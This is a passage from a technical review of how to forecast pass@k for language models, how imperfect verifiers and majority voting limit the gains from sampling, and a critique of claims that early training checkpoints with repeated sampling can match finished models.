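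On a finite benchmark, the failure rate can follow a power law in k, the number of samples per problem, only over a limited range. In a benchmark of 164 problems, one has the smallest nonzero chance p of being solved by a single sample. Once k is well past 1/p for that problem, the failure rate falls exponentially toward the share of problems with p = 0.

### Forecasting with a Beta distribution

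Researchers first forecast pass@k by plotting it on logarithmic axes and extending a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, list several problems with this method. The estimates at different k come from the same outputs, so they are not independent, and some are noisier than others. A power law that holds only at large k may also not show up in a small sample. In their tests, the forecasts often exceeded 100%.

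They fit the spread of difficulty instead. They assume that the problems' success rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. Given α, β and the number of tries, one can calculate how likely any count of successes is, and the method picks the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. This combination is the Beta-binomial model. The forecast is then

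pass@k = 1 − [β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)].

The two middle rows of the table use Beta distributions, with α = 1 and β = 9 for the moderate spread and α = 0.1 and β = 0.9 for the wide one. At large k, the curve follows a power law with exponent α.

Kazdan and colleagues also sample adaptively, drawing each new output for the problem with the fewest successes so far and breaking ties in favor of the problem with the fewest attempts. Easy problems therefore use little of the sampling budget, and most of it goes to the hard problems, which determine pass@k at large k.

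They tested the method on existing sets of 10,000 outputs per problem, fitting the Beta-binomial model to a small part and comparing its forecasts up to k = 1,000 with the full data. The benchmarks covered competition mathematics, programming contests and jailbreaking. The Beta-binomial forecasts were the most accurate across models and datasets, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the older methods'. Schaeffer and colleagues' earlier fit, which sorts estimated success rates into bins before fitting a Beta curve, gave forecasts that were consistently too low at large k.

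The difference is clearest in a simulation with 64 problems and an average of four outputs per problem. At k = 1,000, the typical error was about 0.4 points for the Beta-binomial model and 17 points for the binned fit, both with equal sampling. But Kazdan and colleagues drew the true success rates from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which is a Beta distribution, so their model had the right shape. They note that success rates on a real benchmark may not follow any Beta distribution, in which case more data will not remove the error. The method also requires independent attempts, so it doesn't apply to a model that revises its previous answer.

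### The sigmoid shortcut

Amer and colleagues need a forecast during training, since their stopping rule has to know the smallest k at which the current checkpoint would catch up with the finished model. They draw four outputs per problem, which gives scores at k = 1, 2 and 4, and fit an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

score at k = L/(1 + e^(−g(k − x₀))).

Here L is the ceiling, g sets how steeply the curve rises, and x₀ is the midpoint, where the score is half of L. They then read off the score at k = 8 and report that the curve closely follows TinyLlama's measured scores on HumanEval.

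A sigmoid has the wrong shape for modeling average pass@k as k grows. Going from k samples to k + 1 helps on a problem only if the first k fail and the next succeeds, so it adds the average over problems of p(1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one sample solves the problem. This gain never increases with k, so average pass@k is concave, whereas a sigmoid speeds up until its midpoint. Past the midpoint, a sigmoid approaches its ceiling exponentially, while average pass@k on a benchmark with many hard problems keeps rising slowly for a long time.

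The curve has three parameters, so it usually passes exactly through three points and leaves no error that would reveal a wrong shape. For the first three rows of the table, the sigmoids fitted to k = 1, 2 and 4 have almost stopped rising by k = 8, where they forecast 39%, 34% and 21%. The true values are 57%, 47% and 24%.

The FineMath scores allow a test on real data. After 30 billion tokens of further training, the checkpoint scored 7.5%, 12.9% and 21.5% at k = 1, 2 and 4. The sigmoid through these points has a ceiling of 24.6%, but the measured score at k = 16 was 46.2%. A Beta curve matched to only the first two scores gives 39% at k = 16, which is too low but much closer. For the other three checkpoints, no sigmoid passes through the points, because the score grows by a larger percentage per sample between k = 2 and k = 4 than between k = 1 and k = 2. Average pass@k cannot grow this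 way either. The cause could be noise from having so few questions, or a different way of generating the single outputs.

If a forecast is too low, the developer trains longer or plans for more samples than necessary, but doesn't end up with a model that falls short.

### How far n outputs can reach

Singh and Singh prove that n outputs per problem determine pass@k only up to k = n. For larger k, different distributions of problem difficulty can produce exactly the same data but different values of pass@k. This limit applies even to a forecast with the right shape.

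With one output per problem (n = 1), a developer learns only the average success rate. Testing a million problems would pin that average down at 10%, say, but pass@8 could still be anything from 10% to 57%, as in the table. A second output per problem shows how often both succeed, which is the average of p², and so rules out some of the possibilities. In general, n outputs fix the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n, while pass@k depends on the averages up to p^k. More problems make the known averages more precise, but finding the missing ones requires more outputs per problem.

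Success in k tries is hard to predict from n tries when problems look alike in n tries but not in k. If the model has a 0.005 chance of solving a problem on each try, it will fail all of its first 16 tries 92% of the time. If the chance is 0.00001, it will almost always fail all 16. After 1,000 tries, the model will almost certainly have solved the first problem but not the second.

Singh and Singh measured the effect using the 10,000 outputs per problem that Brown and colleagues published for two Llama 3 models. They calculated which failure rates at k = 1,000 would be possible if the results at n = 16 and n = 64 were known exactly, as they would be with an unlimited supply of similar problems.

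| Model and benchmark | Measured failure rate at k = 1,000 | Possible range, n = 16 | Possible range, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 17% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| 70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| 70B, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| 70B, CodeContests (programming) | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

At n = 16, the top of the range is 1.5 times the bottom for CodeContests and more than 2,600 times the bottom for the larger model on MATH. At n = 64, the ranges are narrow. The limited number of problems in a real benchmark adds further uncertainty. For the 8B model on MATH, a guaranteed 95% interval from 128 problems with 16 outputs each typically runs from almost zero to 42%.

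Singh and Singh also checked the Beta-binomial forecast at n = 64. The failure rates it predicted at k = 1,000 on MATH were about a third too high for the smaller model and 43% too high for the larger one. On GSM8K, it predicted a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 85 times too low. Nearly all the GSM8K failures came from a single problem with p = 0.0013, while every other problem had p above 0.2, and a smooth Beta curve cannot represent such an outlier. The resulting error of 0.2 points in pass@k matters little when choosing how many samples to draw, but it is serious when estimating how often a rare failure will happen.

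Short extrapolations are much safer. For the two Beta distributions in the earlier table, exact results at n = 4 limit pass@8 to 47.0–47.3% for the moderate spread and 23.7–25.3% for the wide one. The sigmoid's forecasts, 34% and 21%, are below these ranges, so its error comes from the shape of the curve and not from a lack of information.

### What a forecast should report

Early stopping relies on small values of k, for which a developer can usually measure pass@k directly instead of forecasting it. Drawing 32 outputs for each HumanEval problem takes at most 2.7 million generated tokens. That is four times k for pass@8 and twice k for pass@16.

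When k is too large for direct measurement, Singh and Singh recommend stating exactly which quantity is being forecast and how the outputs were sampled, including n, the temperature, the length limit and the grader. The forecast should include either the range of values the data allow without assuming a curve or a confidence interval that also accounts for the number of problems. Any figure from a fitted curve should be reported with the name of the curve and tested on data not used for the fit. For example, a developer with 32 outputs per problem can fit the curve to eight of them, forecast pass@32 and compare the forecast with the measured value.

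## Choosing one answer from many samples

A developer without a perfect verifier scores below pass@k. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, call the difference between pass@k and the share of questions for which the chosen answer is correct the generation-verification gap. They drew 100 answers per question from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on one mathematics benchmark and three multiple-choice benchmarks. On average, at least one of the 100 answers was correct for 91.9% of the questions, and the first answer was correct for 68.4%. Choosing the most common answer raised the score to 72.2%, achieving about a sixth of the possible improvement.

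### How a verifier's mistakes limit the gain

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the effect of an imperfect verifier. Suppose a sample is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts a share τ of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. The chance that a sample is correct and passes is a = τp, and the chance that it passes at all is s = τp + f(1 − p). If the program returns a random one of the answers that passed, then

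chance of returning a correct answer = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k).

The first factor, a/s, is the share of passing answers that are correct, and it doesn't depend on k. The second is the chance that at least one sample passes, which approaches 1 as k grows. Their product therefore can't exceed a/s.

The table shows the formula's results for the earlier example, in which the early checkpoint is right 10% of the time and the finished model 57%, assuming a verifier that accepts every correct answer (τ = 1).

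| Wrong answers accepted | p = 10%, eight samples | p = 10%, unlimited samples | p = 57%, unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 55% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 43% | 53% | 93% |
| 30% | 26% | 27% | 82% |

If the verifier accepts one wrong answer in ten, the early checkpoint never reaches 57% on this question, however many samples it draws. Its wrong answers outnumber its correct ones nine to one, so the verifier accepts about as many wrong answers as correct ones. The same verifier works much better for the finished model.

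Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured how checker errors affect the choice of answer. The model had 1 billion parameters and only pre-training, which makes it a fair stand-in for an early checkpoint. It generated 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions. A single answer was correct 20.9% of the time, and at least one of the 32 was correct 77.2% of the time. Hou then randomly reversed some of a perfect checker's verdicts. With 10% reversed, the chosen answer was correct for 53.1% of the questions, and with 30% reversed, for 28.7%. When the checker looked only at whether the answer had the right format, the figure was 21.3%, about the same as for a single answer.

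The checker with 10% of its verdicts reversed therefore kept 57% of the gain. When Hou used that checker to reward the model during training, two runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain from a perfect checker. Training averages over thousands of verdicts, so random errors mostly cancel, whereas choosing an answer depends on the few verdicts for one question. A developer with an unreliable checker may gain more by using it in training than by using it to choose among samples.

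### Unit tests and proof checkers

For a proof checker such as Lean, f is effectively zero, so a user actually gets the pass@k score. But someone must first state the question in the checker's formal language.

Unit tests take almost no compute compared with generating the program, and Iyengar's cost model sets their cost to zero. But some wrong programs pass them. Iyengar compared the original HumanEval tests with a stricter set for 17 models. Among wrong programs, 1.5% of those written by Vicuna-7B, a small chat model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Strong models probably make subtler mistakes, such as writing a program that mishandles a rare input.

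That pattern favours early checkpoints. At an error rate of 1.5%, the early checkpoint in the table would lose only two to three percentage points from its 57%. On programming-contest problems, Iyengar found that stopping at the first answer that passed used 5% to 25% less of the compute budget, with nearly the same success.

Where no tests exist, the model can write them. *CodeMonkeys* (2025), a system for fixing real software bugs, samples many code changes for each bug, each paired with a test. For 69.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, at least one sampled change was correct. But a model can write the same misunderstanding into both the program and its test, and then the wrong program passes.

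### Majority vote

Taking the most common answer needs no second model or tests, only a way to tell when two answers are the same. Equal answers can be written differently, such as 1/√3 and √3/3, so matching them may require algebra software. Hugging Face's 2024 guide *Scaling test-time compute with open models* reports that comparing answers pair by pair this way sometimes took longer than generating them. Converting every answer to a standard form before comparing them solved the problem. Long answers such as essays or programs seldom match, so voting is of little use for them.

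The larger weakness is that voting works only if the correct answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 15% of the time. As k grows, pass@k approaches 100%, but the vote becomes more likely to choose the wrong answer. Something similar often happens in practice. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, Iyengar found that the vote's accuracy stalled near 43% while pass@k rose to 98%. Hugging Face found that the vote's accuracy leveled off after about 64 samples with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

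The gap between pass@k and majority voting is wide even at small k. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) drew four answers per question from models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Pass@4 was 6 points above the majority vote on GSM8K, 12 points on MATH-500 and 18 on JEEBench, which has questions from India's engineering entrance exam. A model's correct answers are more often in the minority on questions it finds harder, so majority voting should fall further below pass@k for an early checkpoint than for the finished model.

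### Models that score whole answers

In best-of-N selection, a reward model scores every answer and the program returns the one with the highest score. Hugging Face found that adding up the scores of identical answers and returning the answer with the highest total consistently did better, because it combines the reward model with majority voting. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares majority voting with a specially trained verifier on 3,483 puzzles in which a model has to reach a target number by arithmetic. Each puzzle had both correct and wrong answers among its 32 samples. Majority voting chose a wrong answer in 24.7% of the puzzles, and the verifier did so in 3.1%.

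General-purpose reward models help much less. In the test by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, the one that ranked highest on a standard leaderboard reached 72.7%, half a percentage point above the vote.

More samples can make the result worse, because each new sample is another chance to find a wrong answer that the reward model overrates. Halder and Pehlevan (2026) show this in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, using a simplified mathematical model where both the truth and the judge's scores follow linear formulas. If the two formulas are close, the error falls steadily as k grows. If they are far enough apart, the error falls to a minimum at some finite k and then rises. They also found a best k in tests on GSM8K with real language models as generator and judge. Developers should therefore measure accuracy after selection at several values of k, because pass@k can only rise and will not show the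 turning point.

Combining many weak verifiers can help if the better ones get more weight. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 33 reward models and language-model judges. Averaging the scores of the ten leading reward models gave 69.1% accuracy, worse than using the best one alone. Their method, Weaver, converts each score to a yes or no and estimates each verifier's accuracy, mostly from how often pairs of verifiers agree. If two verifiers make independent errors, their rate of agreement depends only on their accuracies and on the share of answers that are correct. Correct labels for about 1% of the questions are enough to estimate that share. With 33 verifiers, there are far more pairs than unknown accuracies, so Weaver can solve for the accuracies and use them to weight the votes. It reached 87.7%, closing about four-fifths of the gap between the accuracy of a single answer and pass@100.

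The independence assumption is doubtful. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight of the judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 questions, and found that at least six of the eight accepted the same wrong answer in a third of cases. Choosing by Weaver's combined score reached 86% to 93% on MATH-500, but only about 43% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where a single judge reached 46% to 49%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% on the hardest part of GPQA, with a newer Llama model writing the answers, so Weaver's gain outside mathematics may depend heavily on the set-up.

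Running 33 verifiers takes far more compute than generating the answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a single model with 400 million parameters to imitate the combined score, and it kept more than 98% of the performance. Scoring with it adds 0.57% to the compute for sampling from the 70-billion-parameter model, which is the ratio of the two models' sizes. For TinyLlama, the same scorer would add about 36%.

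### Asking a stronger model to choose

A language model can also judge answers by reading them and reasoning about which is right. Agrawal and colleagues calculated when this judgment should overrule a vote. When a verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is correct are multiplied by τ/f, the rate at which it accepts correct answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. On GSM8K, answers with three of the four votes were correct 77.8% of the time (odds of 3.5 to 1), and answers with one vote were correct 9.7% of the time (about 0.11 to 1). The verifier should therefore overturn a three-to-one vote only if τ/f is above 32.

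When the small models filled in a checklist about their own answers, τ/f was 1.6 on GSM8K, and following their verdicts lowered the score by 2 to 3 points on all three benchmarks. They tended to make the same mistake when checking as when solving. With the same checklist, OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b had a τ/f of 47.5 on GSM8K and 11.8 on MATH-500. It did best when it could reason freely and pick an answer without the checklist, scoring 5.6, 9.6 and 12.7 points above the vote on GSM8K, MATH-500 and JEEBench. These gains closed 71% to 93% of the gap between the vote and pass@4. gpt-oss-120b ran only when the four answers disagreed, and increased the number of tokens by 21% to 69%. It uses only about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, so its tokens take roughly as much compute as the small models' tokens.

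If a stronger model is available to check the answers, it could also answer the questions itself. Agrawal and colleagues did not test how well gpt-oss-120b would do alone. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, warns that a verifier may beat the vote by solving the question instead of judging the candidates. It recommends measuring how much the verifier gains from seeing the candidates. A developer who relies on a stronger model to choose among the early checkpoint's answers may therefore not need the early checkpoint.

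Selection can also lower accuracy when the samples hardly differ. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026), a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters answered GPQA's hardest questions five times each, and in 87.5% of cases all five answers were the same. A perfect selector could have raised accuracy by 3 points. A language-model selector corrected 5 of the 18 cases where the first answer was wrong but another was right, and it replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one in 15 cases.

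### Scoring steps and guiding a search

A process reward model scores a solution after every step, estimating how likely it is to end correctly. The program can use these scores to choose among finished solutions. In experiments by Hugging Face and in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025), using only the score after the last step worked best. The program can also use the scores while the model is still writing. In beam search, it samples several first steps, keeps those with the highest scores, samples several continuations of each, and repeats until the solutions are complete.

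In Hugging Face's tests with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, beam search with 4 samples matched best-of-N selection with 16, and beam search with 16 matched best-of-N with 256. But when one step received a very high score, all the surviving solutions grew from it, and on easy problems with many samples the search then did worse than a plain vote. Diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) avoids this by splitting the samples into groups and running a separate search in each.

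Cinquin and colleagues found no such advantage. They ran a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 23 benchmarks with eight samples per problem. Pass@8 averaged 79.8%, best-of-8 72.7%, beam search 71.9% and the majority vote 71.4%. The searches also generated considerably more tokens. Their weakness was the step scores, whose correlation with correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier, and a search has to use those early scores to decide which solutions to discard. The correlation was also lower on benchmarks unlike GSM8K and MATH, which the scoring model was trained on. An early checkpoint's solutions may also be unfamiliar to a scoring model, because it was probably trained on the solutions of finished models.

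### The FineMath experiment

Amer and colleagues tested selection on early checkpoints only once. They used a majority vote and DVTS to choose among the MATH-500 answers from the four FineMath checkpoints, which were saved after 10, 30, 40 and 50 billion tokens of further training. A process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters guided the DVTS search. The naive version of DVTS returned the answer with the highest score, and the weighted version added up the scores of identical answers.

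The 10-billion-token checkpoint has a pass@16 of 53.76%, but it scores only 19.35% when weighted selection picks one of the 16 samples. That is still above the 15.05% that the 50-billion-token checkpoint scores with one output, and Amer and colleagues present it as evidence that their claim holds when one answer has to be selected. With 16 samples and weighted selection, the 50-billion-token checkpoint scores 37.63%.

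Converting the percentages back to solved problems, out of an apparent 93, gives this table.

| Samples | 10B tokens: pass@k | 10B: vote | 10B: weighted | 50B tokens: pass@k | 50B: vote | 50B: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 23 | 11 | 12 | 27 | 17 | 20 |
| 16 | 50 | 18 | 18 | 55 | 34 | 35 |
| 64 | 69 | 24 | 32 | 71 | 38 | 41 |

At k = 16, the early checkpoint solves 18 problems and the other checkpoint solves 14. Even if the early checkpoint solved all 14 of the other's problems and 4 more, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.125, well above the usual 0.05 threshold. With one output per problem, the four checkpoints solve 12, 7, 11 and 14 problems, in order of training, so differences of this size also appear between checkpoints for no obvious reason.

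By pass@k, the 10-billion-token checkpoint needs only two samples to match the later one's single output, and each solves 14 problems. With weighted selection, it is still behind at four samples and first gets ahead at 16, the next value tested. Using pass@k would therefore have made the early checkpoint seem to need several times less compute to run than it does.

The later checkpoint also gains more from selection. At k = 16, weighted selection adds 6 problems to the early checkpoint's single-output score and 21 to the later one's, while a perfect verifier would add 38 and 41. At k = 64, the two checkpoints have nearly the same pass@k, 69 against 71, but differ by 9 problems after weighted selection. The extra 40 billion tokens barely changed which problems the model could solve in 64 tries, but they made its correct answers more frequent, which helps both the vote and the weighted search.

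In an appendix, Amer and colleagues say that DVTS with four samples raises the 10-billion-token checkpoint to 24.73%, ahead of the 50-billion-token checkpoint's 18.28% with two samples. But in their results table, both figures are pass@k. The later checkpoint is ahead on the weighted DVTS score, with 13 problems solved (13.98%) against 12 (12.90%). They also report a "compute-optimal search" that solves 27 problems with the early checkpoint at k = 16, more than any of the three methods it chooses between. It must be picking different methods for different problems based on which one succeeded, which a deployed system would not know. Amer and colleagues call it an approximate upper bound.

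### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

Automatic graders for mathematics usually compare only the final answer, so they count a solution as correct even if it reaches that answer through faulty reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions step by step and mark skipped reasoning, faulty logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. In one solution, the model assumed the values of a function at three points without justification and still reached the right answer.

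These lucky answers persisted however many samples the model drew. They were more common on harder benchmarks and in general models than in models specialised in mathematics. They distorted pass@k most. On AIME, a hard competition for American high-school students, pass@k was far above best-of-N selection when a program graded the answers, but much of the difference disappeared when people graded them. When a selector misses a sample graded as correct, that sample is therefore sometimes only a lucky one.

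Repeated sampling raises pass@k through lucky guesses as well as through skill. If a model has a 2% chance of guessing the right answer to a problem it cannot solve, its pass@1 on that problem is 2%, its pass@16 is 28% and its pass@64 is 73%. Most competition problems are hard for an early checkpoint, so luck probably accounts for a larger share of its pass@k than of the finished model's. Language models are little help in catching lucky answers, since even GPT-4o did poorly at spotting the faults that people had marked.

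### Where pass@k is a fair measure

Multiple-choice questions are the clearest case where pass@k means little. With four options, pure guessing scores 25% with one answer and 90% with eight. DROP, GSM8K and MATH-500 are harder to guess, but a user who asks such a question has no answer key, so accuracy after selection, with the verifier's compute included, is the figure to compare with the finished model's score. (Methods that draw better samples without any verifier avoid the problem, and can be scored like a single output.)

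Pass@k is a fair measure when the user can check an answer easily and reliably. Formal proofs meet that condition, and so do puzzles whose solutions the user can confirm with simple arithmetic. Programs meet it if the tests are written before the program and cover what the user cares about, as when a developer has to make a failing test pass without breaking the others. Of the four benchmarks that Amer and colleagues rely on most, only HumanEval comes close, and its pass@8 reflects what a programmer would get if they had already written the tests.

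## Comparing an early checkpoint with the finished model

Most published comparisons between early and finished models use HumanEval. An early checkpoint can look better or worse than the finished model depending on what the researcher holds fixed. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a paper on models that run the same layers several times, points out more generally that matching two models on one resource, such as training tokens, does not match them on others, such as inference compute.

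### Three comparisons

Amer and colleagues base their claim on comparing k samples from the early checkpoint with one output from the finished model. If the early checkpoint scores higher, a developer knows that less training is enough to reach a certain score, but not whether the skipped training was useful, because the two models differ in both training and number of samples.

Drawing the same number of samples, k, from both models leaves training as the only difference between them. The remaining performance gap is how much the skipped training would help a developer who is going to draw k samples anyway.

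The strictest comparison gives both models the same inference compute and lets the finished model use it in the best way available. Two checkpoints of one model use the same FLOPs per token, so drawing the same number of samples, k, from each usually takes equal compute. Comparing them at equal k is less strict if the early checkpoint writes longer answers, or if the finished model could use the compute better than by drawing more samples.

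Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, applied this strict standard to another way of using extra inference compute. They made trained models run a block of layers twice for each token, which adds 25% to 29% to the compute per token. Each looped model first had to beat a twin with the same training but no loop, and then the best result a model without the loop could get from the same FLOPs, for example by allowing longer answers. On GSM8K and MATH-500, a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters passed both tests. Models with 4 and 9 billion parameters gained nothing from the loop, even when its extra compute was ignored.

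The results for the smallest model also show that improving only one side can easily distort a comparison. Small models often reason until they hit the length limit and never write an answer. A simple rule that cuts off the reasoning shortly before the limit raised the model without the loop from 44% to 54%, above the looped model's 48%. When both models used the rule, the looped model was ahead again, 57.3% to 54.8%. For two checkpoints, the equivalent precaution is to give both the best temperature, prompt format and stopping rule that either could use.

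Stopping training early saves training compute, whereas adding a loop to a trained model does not, so the loop has no advantage if it performs worse at equal FLOPs. An early checkpoint can perform worse at equal inference compute and still use less compute overall, until the developer has served enough answers to use up the training compute saved. So the most useful result is how many samples the early checkpoint needs to match the finished model when the finished model also draws several samples.

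### TinyLlama on HumanEval

In their headline result, Amer and colleagues compare eight samples from an early checkpoint with one output from the finished model. They stopped TinyLlama after 7.56% of its training compute, and its pass@8 on HumanEval was 0.45 points above the finished model's single-output score, a lead of about three-quarters of one problem. Stopping there saves 92.44% of the training compute, or 85.5% by their count once they include the sampling they did during training.

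In the same paper, Amer and colleagues also stopped training TinyLlama at several other points, and those results allow a comparison at equal k. They report the difference between each checkpoint's scores and the finished model's single-output score, which was 9.15%. I added these differences to 9.15% to get the scores in the table below.

| Training compute used | One output | Eight samples (pass@8) |
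|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 4.2% | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| 6.7% | 6.1% | 7.7% |
| 7.6% (the headline checkpoint) | not given | 9.6% |
| 29.8% | 7.9% | 9.3% |
| 100% | 9.15% | 12.2% |

With eight samples each, the finished model leads the headline checkpoint by 2.6 points, or about four problems.

The headline checkpoint also scores suspiciously well for its place in the run. The checkpoint just before it in the table had nearly as much training but solves three fewer problems with eight samples. The checkpoint at 29.8%, with almost four times as much training, scores slightly lower. A search for the earliest checkpoint that beats a target tends to pick one that scored well by chance. Without the headline checkpoint, the table would show TinyLlama's pass@8 overtaking the finished model's single output somewhere between 6.7% and 29.8% of the run. The saving in training could then be from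 70% to 93%, and even 70% would be large.

Comparing the early checkpoint with the finished model is more informative when both get several samples. Amer and colleagues report that, with 16 samples, a checkpoint with 90.76% less training compute scored 4.3 points above the finished model's single output, or about 13.5%. With eight samples, the finished model scored 12.2%, and a checkpoint with almost the same amount of training as the early one scored only about 9.8%. So after about a tenth of its training, TinyLlama needs somewhere between 8 and 16 samples to match the finished model with eight.

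Amer and colleagues report a similar pattern on DROP, a benchmark of questions about a passage, with savings of up to 92%. Their MATH-500 results are less useful. The finished TinyLlama solved none of the problems, so any checkpoint that solves a single problem in k tries "beats" it. They therefore trained the model on more data, including Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written textbooks and stories. They trained some of the resulting checkpoints from scratch on Cosmopedia and fine-tuned others. Because these checkpoints don't come from a single training run, the results can't show how stopping one run early would have affected performance.

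### Qwen3 on school mathematics

To test a larger model, Amer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a finished Alibaba model with about 30 billion parameters, on GSM8K for one epoch (one pass through the training problems) and saved their own checkpoints along the way. An early checkpoint with two samples beat the final checkpoint by more than 10%, and pass@k went up and down over the run.

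This experiment is a weak test of the main claim because nearly all of the model's training happened before the experiment began. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems. At 250 tokens each, one epoch is under 2 million tokens, whereas pre-training runs use trillions. Skipping the whole epoch would save only enough compute for about 22,000 extra samples of 250 tokens, which a busy service could generate in minutes.

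The size of the gain is also a warning sign. Whether "more than 10%" means percentage points or a relative increase, the final checkpoint must have scored below 91%, since no score can exceed 100%. Sukthanker and Cameron measured 89.4% on GSM8K for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model from the same family, without any fine-tuning on the benchmark. Different test set-ups may partly explain why the larger model did not score much higher, but its fine-tuning may also have done little good or even some harm. If it did harm, as prolonged training on the same problems did to pass@100 for Cobbe and colleagues, the early checkpoint scored higher because later training made the model worse. A developer would want to know how the original Qwen3 model does with two samples, since that option needs no further training.

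### Pythia: about two samples for one

The Pythia results are the most useful, because the two checkpoints come from one ordinary pre-training run and Amer and colleagues report both at several values of k. They compared step 80,000 with the final step, 143,000, for models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Stopping at step 80,000 saves 44% of the training compute. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model on HumanEval, the result depends on which figures one puts side by side:

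| Samples, early against finished | Step 80,000 | Step 143,000 | Early checkpoint's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 against 1 | 8.84% | 6.7% | +2.1 points |
| 4 against 4 | 6.47% | 8.38% | −1.9 points |
| 8 against 8 | 8.84% | 11.02% | −2.2 points |
| 8 against 4 | 8.84% | 8.38% | +0.5 points |
| 16 against 8 | 11.49% | 11.02% | +0.5 points |

Amer and colleagues give the first row as one of their main results. In the next two rows, both models have the same k and the finished model scores higher, as it does almost everywhere in the Pythia results. In the last two rows, the early checkpoint has twice as many samples and is ahead by less than one problem. So the last 44% of training helped about as much as doubling the number of samples.

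On HumanEval, the 6.9-billion-parameter model also needs twice as many samples at step 80,000 to match the finished model, and the 1-billion-parameter model needs more than twice as many. On GSM8K, the two checkpoints barely differ at any model size, so the early one hardly needs extra samples. But a developer usually serves one checkpoint for every kind of request, so an early checkpoint used for both programming and arithmetic would still need the extra samples for programming.

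The two-for-one ratio is a rough estimate because, with 164 problems, the equal-k gaps of 1.9 and 2.2 points amount to only three or four problems each. The agreement between k = 4 and k = 8 is also weaker evidence than it looks, since both comparisons use the same two models and the same problems.

### The single-output scores

The early 2.8-billion-parameter checkpoint scores 8.5% with a single output, which is higher than its pass@4, so Amer and colleagues almost certainly generated the single outputs in a different way. TinyLlama's earliest checkpoint has the same problem, scoring 4.9% with one output and 3.8% with eight samples.

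A common convention would explain it. *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models* (2025), for example, reports pass@1 with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, and pass@10 with samples drawn at a temperature of 0.8. Greedy decoding usually gives a better answer than one random sample, and a user who gets only one answer would want the better method. That makes greedy decoding a fair baseline for the finished model, and a harder one to beat. But a greedy score can't serve as the k = 1 point on a pass@k curve measured by sampling. The early Pythia checkpoint has a pass@4 of 6.47%, so its pass@1 at temperature 0.8 must lie between a quarter of that, about 1.6%, and 6.47%.

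The single-output scores cause a bigger problem for the "8 against 1" row. The early checkpoint solved 14 problems (8.5%) and the finished model solved 11 (6.7%), so the early checkpoint was already ahead, and seven more samples added only 0.3 points. Read literally, these figures suggest that the second half of training made the model worse and that repeated sampling had almost no effect on the result.

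Luck is a more likely explanation. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, the same collection of text and code that EleutherAI used for Pythia. With one sample at the best of three temperatures, GPT-Neo scored 6.4%, close to the finished Pythia model's 6.7%. Chia, Hong and colleagues (2023) report in *INSTRUCTEVAL*, the test suite that Amer and colleagues built on, that a chat model made from the 12-billion-parameter Pythia scored 8.5%, 0.6 points below the original, which puts the original at 9.1%. A half-trained model less than a quarter of that size would not normally come within a point of it, and solving three more problems by luck would be enough to explain the gap between the two checkpoints.

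### Errors and settings in the Pythia table

Amer and colleagues print the number of training tokens for the Pythia checkpoints in trillions, but the unit should be billions. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) gives 2 million tokens per training step for every Pythia model, which makes about 168 billion tokens by step 80,000 and 300 billion by the end. Amer and colleagues' own compute count for the full run is consistent with this, since 300 trillion tokens would have taken more than a thousand times as much compute. The mistake doesn't affect the 44% saving, which depends only on the ratio of the two step counts, but putting the printed token counts into the break-even formula gives an answer a thousand times too large.

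Numerical precision may also affect the comparison. Amer and colleagues ran the models with 16-bit numbers, while *Language Model Behavioral Phases* used 32-bit numbers for every Pythia model because of a known problem with the 16-bit format that EleutherAI used during training. If 16-bit rounding hurts some checkpoints more than others, it could cause part of the difference between two checkpoints. A researcher could check this by rerunning both at 32 bits.

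### How much use the Pythia saving covers

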